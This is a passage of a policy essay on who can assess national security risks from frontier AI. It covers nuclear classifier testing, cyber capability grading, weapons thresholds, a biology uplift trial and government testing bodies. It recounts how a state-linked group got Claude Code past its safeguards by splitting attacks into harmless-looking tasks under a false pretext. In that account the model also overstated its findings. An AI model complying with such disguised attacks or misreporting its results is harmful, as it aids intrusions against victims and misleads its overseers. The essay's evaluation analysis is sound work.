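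Nuclear risk differs from cyber and biological risk because even testing a model may require secret information. The tester has to know whether the model's answer to a hard question about weapon design is right. In cyber security, a tester can usually see whether the model broke into the test network. In biology, enough of the science is published that companies and independent evaluators have done a good deal of testing themselves, as they have in cyber security.

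The information outsiders need but lack for assessing loss of control usually belongs to the developer: its training records, its unreleased models and the logs of what its agents have done. Anthropic itself assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described together in September 2026. It put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain. METR, which is not a government body, also tested the models. An intelligence service might know that a hostile state planned to steal such a model, but theft is a separate danger.

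Zelikow and colleagues still want governments to evaluate loss of control, for a reason that has little to do with secrets. They argue that a government needs to know enough about the most advanced models to decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure them. A government might reasonably want that knowledge even if an independent laboratory could supply all of it.

Biden divided the work in a similar way in NSM-25. The Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified testing before release, except for nuclear risks. Biden gave the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, 120 days to become able to run rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyber attacks. The Energy Department had the same deadline to seek the ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks, using restricted data and secret information about threats.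 It was to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the model both as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training to make it more capable.

Classified testing of AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks was at an earlier stage. Biden gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to write a plan for it, and the Energy Department 270 days to start a pilot project. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. A state that secretly studies how AI could help make biological weapons has a harder time convincing other states that it isn't making them, because it can't reduce suspicion by publishing its work, as a university laboratory can.

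NSM-25 does not support the strict claim that only governments can assess national security risks. All the testing of private companies' models was to be voluntary, and Biden also told the AI Safety Institute to publish guidance for developers on measuring whether their models could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyber attacks. He would have had little reason to do so if he thought developers couldn't measure these things.

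Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The published text of NSPM-11 is mostly about helping the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI quickly and making sure that no supplier can switch it off. Unlike the memorandum, it does not list which agency should test for which danger. Trump did ask the director of the National Security Agency and the intelligence chiefs for standard testing methods within 120 days, and called for a plan that would include a test range for national security uses of AI. He also promised a classified annex, which may contain more.

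Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that created a framework for assessing frontier models, as DeCesare (2026) explains in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*. So the American government didn't abandon assessment, but within two years a president had changed which agencies were told to do it. The special treatment of nuclear information is more durable because it rests on an act of Congress.

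### Nuclear information that is secret from birth

Most information in the United States is free to share until an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reverses this for certain information about nuclear weapons, known as restricted data. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that such information is classified from the moment it exists, whether it comes from a government physicist or a student working alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Anyone who communicates or receives restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use it to do so, can face a fine and prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

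Two incidents from the 1970s show how broadly the doctrine can apply. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Three years later the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public material to explain how the hydrogen bomb works in an article for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that putting certain ideas together for the first time was dangerous. A judge, with some apprehension, temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case before a final ruling because similar information had appeared elsewhere, and the magazine printed the article.

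Language models are good at combining scattered facts, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think it might well be illegal for a model to produce instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if it had learned only from public sources. If a developer published the model's weights and users could extract the information from them, the weights themselves might be secret from birth. If the model were closed, so that its developer could filter its answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret from birth. These predictions could easily be wrong, because they concern how courts would apply a 1954 law to a technology its drafters did not foresee.

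The doctrine makes private testing legally awkward. To mark a model's answer about weapon design, an examiner needs the correct answer. A physicist without a clearance who worked it out from textbooks might create restricted data, and showing it to a colleague could be an offence if the physicist had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's public warning that its models might soon pose nuclear risks could also make it easier for a court to find that the company had reason to believe its model's answers would cause harm. A cautious company therefore has a good reason to let the government do the testing.

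Phillips argued that if even an average student could design a bomb, the government needed stronger controls on plutonium. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that reproduces a bomb design. A group with a working design still can't build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the danger from the model depends on who is looking for the material and how well its owners guard it. Governments hold most of that information too. For nuclear weapons, then, the state has important secrets about capability, threat and vulnerability, more so than for any of the other dangers.

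### How the US government tested Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists tried to find out whether people could get dangerous nuclear information out of the model. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

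In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the work had led to a safeguard. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides built it even though they could not show each other everything. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment, then compiled a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic then used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

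NNSA and Anthropic still had to test the classifier. NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the results, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

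In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test seems to have included few harmless prompts. If every mistake was a missed weapons prompt, the misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of weapons prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) concerned weapons. A test of 300 prompts would then include about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4% at the usual 95% confidence level.

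A false-alarm rate that high would matter in real use, where very few nuclear conversations are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask about nuclear topics and ten of them want to build a weapon. At a 1% rate, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East, but a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no rates for real traffic, so it's hard to say how well the classifier performs there.

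Much of the assessment also stayed secret. Anthropic's announcement of the classifier included the classifier's test scores but not the list of warning signs or what NNSA had learned in a year of attacking Claude. A reader can't tell from the announcement whether Claude would have helped someone build a bomb, or whether a newer model would help more than an older one. The classifier doesn't show this either, because it identifies worrying questions but doesn't measure how much the answers would help.

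Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argued that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The cases of Phillips and Morland partly answer her argument, because neither had access to classified documents and the government still tried to suppress their work. But Khlaaf is right that a classifier flagging few dangerous conversations isn't evidence that Claude had dangerous knowledge.

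The NNSA project is the best available evidence for the state's special role, since Anthropic acknowledged that nuclear secrecy makes these risks hard for a company to evaluate alone. It also shows a limit to that role. NNSA needed secret information to work out what to look for, but once it had turned that information into a list it could share with Anthropic, the company could build and run the classifier on its own. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could do the same with NNSA.

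### Whether only the state is impartial

Unlike a developer, a government doesn't earn money from the model it is judging, and it is supposed to care about harm to people who aren't customers. That makes it more impartial in one important respect, but governments have interests of their own.

Governments buy AI, and their armed forces want the best models. NSPM-11 commits the American government to bringing frontier models into military and intelligence work without delay, which could make officials reluctant to find fault with a model they want to use. Zelikow and colleagues add a less obvious conflict of interest, which is that governments that depend on private companies to evaluate threats and build defences have an indirect interest in keeping those companies profitable and well funded. The state would then share some of the developer's motive for a favourable result.

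Politics can also have the opposite effect. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). On 4 March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using Claude in military work. Anthropic called this a punishment in a contract dispute, as Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

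The dispute also reached the nuclear work. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A developer in open conflict with the government has reason to wonder whether its next assessment will be fair, and outsiders can't check if the evidence is classified. None of this shows that officials altered the result of a safety test.

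Biden had partly anticipated the problem in NSM-25, under which the AI Safety Institute judged models' dangers, while the agencies that wanted to use a model for national security judged whether it suited them. Zelikow and colleagues similarly want evaluators to work at arm's length from regulators. An independent body that neither sells nor buys models could avoid both conflicts of interest, so governments aren't the only ones that can assess models impartially.

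### Whether only the state has the authority

The claim that only governments can assess national security risks is closest to true when it refers to authority, but it then applies mainly to decisions rather than assessments. A company can choose not to release its own model, and an independent evaluator can advise it not to, but neither can force an unwilling developer to withhold a model.

In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model, citing security concerns, Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. They call the move unprecedented. The government has more specific powers over nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson think that if officials suspected that a model was revealing restricted data, they could subpoena its developer to evaluate the model's answers.

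Legal power can also give an assessor access to AI companies. Zelikow and colleagues point to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They say it also gives broad authority to find out what AI companies are doing. That authority could help a government get information that developers hold, which secret intelligence could not replace and which an independent evaluator has to ask for.

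A government that can demand access to a model may not know how to test it, but it can act on assessments made by others. Aviation regulators, for example, can ground an aircraft because of a fault that its manufacturer or a private engineer discovered. A government could likewise restrict a model based on private tests, adding classified information only where the assessment depended on it.

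## What companies and independent evaluators have assessed

Companies and independent researchers have already produced many tests that a government could act on. Most of their work concerns capability, one of the four kinds of information that a national security assessment needs. Some concerns threats and vulnerabilities, and very little concerns consequences, although information about consequences is the least secret of the four.

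### How OpenAI classed Astra as a critical cyber risk

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model gets the highest cybersecurity grade, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about, and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

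OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this grade for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's evidence.

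Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and used them in an attack.

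OpenAI then had experts test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a web page, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is good evidence of capability, and better than a test score, because an attack on real software either works or doesn't. It is also direct evidence of vulnerability, since the flaws were in programs that people use, and OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers. None of this required secret information. The evidence is weakest for the first condition's claim about "many" critical systems. OpenAI's published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, so the broader claim depends on inference or on results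 it didn't publish. OpenAI also didn't explain how much the experts steered the model.

OpenAI's announcement says almost nothing about who would use such a model or how much damage they could do. The company went directly from assessing the model's capabilities to deciding on its release, based on its safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters to catch requests that the model fails to refuse. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

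A developer's assessment of its own model is easier to believe when it is inconvenient for the developer. Because of the Critical grade, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before release, and it delayed parts of the model's development while it did so. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking can also help promote it, but the working attacks make exaggeration less likely. OpenAI's later conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" most needs an outside check, because the company needed that conclusion to sell the model. In August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing Astra's capabilities, but capability tests would not show whether the safeguards were good enough.

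### Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

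The first judgement is more a precaution than a finding. Anthropic (2026) explained in its online summaries of its models' safety tests that Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively" treated as able to give this help. It admitted, when discussing one of those models, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. Caution makes sense because wrongly treating a model as dangerous mostly means blocking some harmless requests, while the opposite mistake could lead to many deaths.

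The second judgement depended heavily on experts Anthropic had asked to probe the model. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and the experts found that it had the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. It struggled to come up with new ideas, and it sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific mistakes that users without expertise in the subject missed. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

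The model's mistakes would mislead a beginner. A state weapons programme would catch many of them but would have less need of the model. The difficult case is a group that can spot the errors but lacks one specialist whose work the model could partly do. Anthropic can't determine by testing Claude whether any such group exists, because that is a question about potential attackers.

Anthropic's thresholds already contain assumptions about attackers, because each describes the kind of person or team that the model might help. Anthropic can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated one for novel weapons among recent changes to its policy. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' documents, apparently describes the same revision. The threshold used to be about helping moderately resourced teams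 that had expert support, and is now about whether a model could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic called this a clarification. But the change could matter in a close case, because a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its best people might meet the old description and not the new one.

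The CB-2 verdict for Opus 5.5 had little practical effect, because Anthropic restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research anyway. Less capable models that Anthropic treats as CB-1, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, don't have that restriction.

In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic went beyond assessing capability and judged that, with its safeguards in place, the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe was "low but not negligible". This is a full national security risk assessment, because reaching that conclusion requires some view of who the attackers are and what they could do. Companies therefore do make these assessments, so Sunak's claim depends on his word "properly". Anthropic's conclusion is hard to check because "low" has no number attached, and its view of the attackers is the part most likely to be incomplete.

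### A spying campaign that Anthropic saw on its own service

Developers can sometimes observe real threats. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group.

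By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude its instructions. They bypassed its training by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and telling it that it worked for a security company testing a client's defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and alerted the victims and the authorities.

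This case counts against the idea that only states know about threats. The best evidence, the group's instructions to Claude, was on Anthropic's servers, where an intelligence agency wouldn't normally see it. The company learned whom the group was targeting, how it worked and how much it relied on AI.

Outside security researchers criticised the report for leaving out technical details that such reports usually include, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or ways to recognise their software. Without these, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them, and nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that China was responsible or that Claude had done as much as the company claimed. Some critics suspected exaggeration, since a company that sells AI for cyber defence can benefit from alarming stories about AI attacks. Anthropic also had to correct its initial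 claim that the attack involved thousands of requests per second, saying instead that it involved thousands in total, often several per second.

This means that readers have to take Anthropic's most important claims on trust, as they would an intelligence agency's, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic invented the campaign. A state could add most on the claim about China, because it could compare what Anthropic saw with intercepted messages and the group's earlier operations. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and would lose sight of the group if it moved to another model.

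### A laboratory trial with beginners

The most direct way to measure uplift for biological weapons is to compare what people achieve in a laboratory with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The tasks used harmless materials but followed the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies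 they needed.

Hong and colleagues mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus), and very few did.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
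| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

People with AI did slightly worse, but the trial was too small to show much. Their success rate was 0.79 times that of people without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

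Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the range of plausible values included no effect. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

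The effect was small partly because the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, and beginners couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone than by reading.

The trial measured uplift without any secret information, and it corrected the belief, shared by the experts who planned it and those who forecast its results, that AI would more than double the success rate. But it is a poor guide to the risk from today's models, because it ended 13 months before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. When the researchers published their results in February 2026, they warned that newer tools made fewer of the mistakes they had seen. Models tested in a trial on this scale are no longer at the frontier by the time it is finished. The researchers also supplied the laboratory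 and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial didn't measure how many people could get far enough to start.

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial with funding from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Staff at six AI companies, including the three whose models the participants used, helped with the design and operations. The Forum also had one representative on the advisory board that approved publication. These ties are closer than ideal, because a finding that AI gives little help suits the companies. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main comparison before the trial began. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues also published evidence that AI had helped people get further,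 which is less convenient for the companies. These precautions make it unlikely that the funding distorted the results, though they can't rule out an influence on the choice of question.

### A chemistry test designed with the government

Private and public evaluators can divide the work of testing AI, as they did with DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale, an American company that builds tests for AI developers and governments, designed it with CAISSI, the US testing centre, under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

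The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and people with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train their models on them. It tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%.

Scale's researchers were more surprised by which questions the models answered. They had expected models to refuse risky questions with little benefit and to answer low-risk questions with more benefit, but they found no such pattern. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

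DualChem therefore gives information about both capability and safeguards. The research lead, Madhu Sehwag, described it as a way to study how much a beginner could gain from a model, but a written test can't measure that by itself. A model that is right half the time might help a chemist who can recognise the wrong answers but be useless to someone who can't. The laboratory trial showed how large that difference can be.

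In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026), Scale AI proposed that government should choose which dangers to test for, outside firms should build and run the tests, and government should interpret the results. Max Fenkell, who leads the company's policy work, told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis". Scale would profit from this arrangement because it sells the tests, but leaving the interpretation to government is also a concession, since the company has good reason to claim a larger role for itself. On Scale's view, private evaluators are better at measuring a model than at judging what the results mean for national security.

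### Who grants access, who pays and who knows the secrets

Scale's main complaint about the existing system is that developers control what gets tested, how it is tested, and what the public learns. This fairly describes the Astra decision, in which OpenAI set the threshold, chose the tests, graded the results and decided which to publish. An independent evaluator can fix this only as far as the developer allows.

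Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR as one of the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. According to METR (2026), it had access to the model for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, or whether AI had already done so. It said it had not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

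METR's results matched Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research, which makes that conclusion more credible, but they provide no information about chemical or biological weapons. A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested the model could easily assume they had checked everything.

The unpaid agreement removes one reason for METR to be lenient, but METR still depends on developers for access, and they can decline to invite a harsh critic back. There is no sign that this has softened METR's findings. METR depended on OpenAI in the same way when OpenAI set limits on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The problem is easier to avoid after release, when anyone can pay to use a model unless the developer closes their account, and open models remove it completely. It is hardest to avoid with unreleased models and with versions that lack safeguards, such as those that participants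 used in the laboratory trial.

Governments have the same problem when they rely on voluntary access. A legal right to examine models would remove much of it for both governments and independent evaluators.

Financial conflicts of interest are a more serious worry for firms that sell evaluations. Scale has worked for leading developers since 2023, and in 2025 Meta, which makes its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company. A government contract gives Scale another customer to please, which may offset the developers' influence but doesn't make Scale neutral. DualChem's questions are private to stop developers from cheating, but this also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. CAISSI's involvement partly solves these problems, since the centre can look at the questions and has no stake in any model's sales.

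The objection that outsiders lack secret intelligence applies more to some of these cases than to others. It hardly affects the assessment of Astra's abilities, because a model that can break into a well-protected browser by itself is dangerous if any of a wide range of people use it. Measuring uplift in the laboratory trial didn't require secret intelligence either, but judging whether a 1.4-fold improvement mattered would require knowing how many people were trying and how close they were to succeeding.

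Secret intelligence could matter most to Anthropic's judgment about new weapons, because a model that can't replace a leading specialist might still solve the one problem a particular group is stuck on. An intelligence agency could describe that problem to Anthropic's experts without revealing its sources, much as NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs. The experts could then test the model on that problem.

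## How governments have assessed these risks in practice

If only governments can properly assess risks to national security, their assessments should contain something that other assessments don't, which could come from secret intelligence. But a government also needs access to the models, people who know how to test them, and officials who are free to report results that ministers or companies dislike. Outsiders can't judge the work unless the government publishes some of it. Britain and the United States both announced testing bodies around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, and three years later the two were in very different conditions.

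### Britain's AI Security Institute

In the spring of 2026 UK AISI had about 100 employees, who had come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star. The government had backed it with £360m (about $480m). Adam Beaumont, its interim director, was previously a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency. The institute works with the security agencies to identify new threats, so its testers can, in principle, find out what real attackers are trying to do.

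The institute can't match what companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up packages worth millions of dollars to join. It therefore depends on people willing to take a large pay cut for a while, which some of them call a government "tour of duty". The institute has recruited skilled testers this way, but some may later want jobs at the companies whose models they test. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, had a more direct conflict of interest, so he sold his stake after he joined.

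UK AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their leading models. Companies voluntarily let it test new models, partly because it tells them about weaknesses they can then fix.

Voluntary access worked well in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

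### A simulated attack on a company's network

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports UK AISI's findings. The institute first tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete tasks of that difficulty before April 2025.

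A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also used a second simulation, Cooling Tower, of an attack on an industrial control system.

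| Model | The Last Ones, attempts completed | Cooling Tower, attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If both versions had a 45% success rate, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because no model had finished that simulation before. UK AISI also noted that a developer can improve a model noticeably without releasing a new one. Any assessment made before release, whether by a government or anyone else, may therefore be out of date within months.

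The published test does not seem to have required secret knowledge. To build it, UK AISI needed people who understood how to break into networks, and private security companies employ many such people. To score it, the institute only had to see how far the model got. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the private company XBOW also reported findings on Mythos. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI researchers used only public evidence to try to settle whether Anthropic was exaggerating, as sceptics had suggested. The sceptics' main argument also relied on public information, namely that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

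Access to Mythos Preview was the scarce resource, and Anthropic controlled it. Even access was not limited to governments, because Anthropic had given the model to about 50 organisations to find and repair flaws in their software.

The published results cover capability but leave out most of what a national security assessment needs, including who would use such a model and how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one. UK AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, which suggests that the existing ones are a poor guide to attacks on actively defended networks. The institute may have told the security agencies much more, since it shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its links with intelligence would be most useful in that private work. The Mythos evaluation is therefore good evidence that a government can test a frontier model quickly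 and well, but it doesn't support the claim that only a government can.

### The American testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their new models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar terms in 2024. The agreements were voluntary, but they gave the government unusually good access. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the companies agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards.

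CAISI also oversees a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. This arrangement is close to ideal for the kind of assessment the British government had in mind in 2023, because a civilian centre has the models and the testing skills, and its partners know the threats, the military networks and the nuclear secrets.

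The announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department did not immediately explain why. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. The removal did not end the agreements, but it was an early sign that the White House wanted more control over what the centre made public.

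### A classified benchmark for cyber attacks

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for companies to take part in. The process has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities are above a certain threshold.
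2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

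Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for any model.

The state's special knowledge is more relevant here than in the Mythos test. The NSA knows about foreign hackers' tools and about weaknesses in military networks, so it could build a benchmark that no company could. Publishing that benchmark would reveal some of what the agency knows. But the order's benchmark covers only cyber attacks. A model that was no better at hacking than its predecessors but could help make a biological weapon would not count as a covered frontier model.

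The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Keeping the test secret leaves fewer people who could notice mistakes in its design. For example, if the benchmark rewarded a model for finding many minor flaws but gave it little credit for combining two of them into a serious attack, the NSA might put a dangerous model below the threshold, and nobody outside the process would know. The agency may also have a conflict of interest, since it gathers intelligence from foreign networks and might want to use the models it is judging.

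Several checks limit these concerns. Trump required the NSA's director to consult other agencies, some of which defend civilian networks and would want to know about a dangerous model. Officials can also share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and a developer that disagreed could run its own tests, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the officials decide what is appropriate, and the federation notes that they have published no criteria for choosing trusted partners either. A company could lack access to a model that its competitors already use and not know how to qualify for it.

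### The unpublished framework

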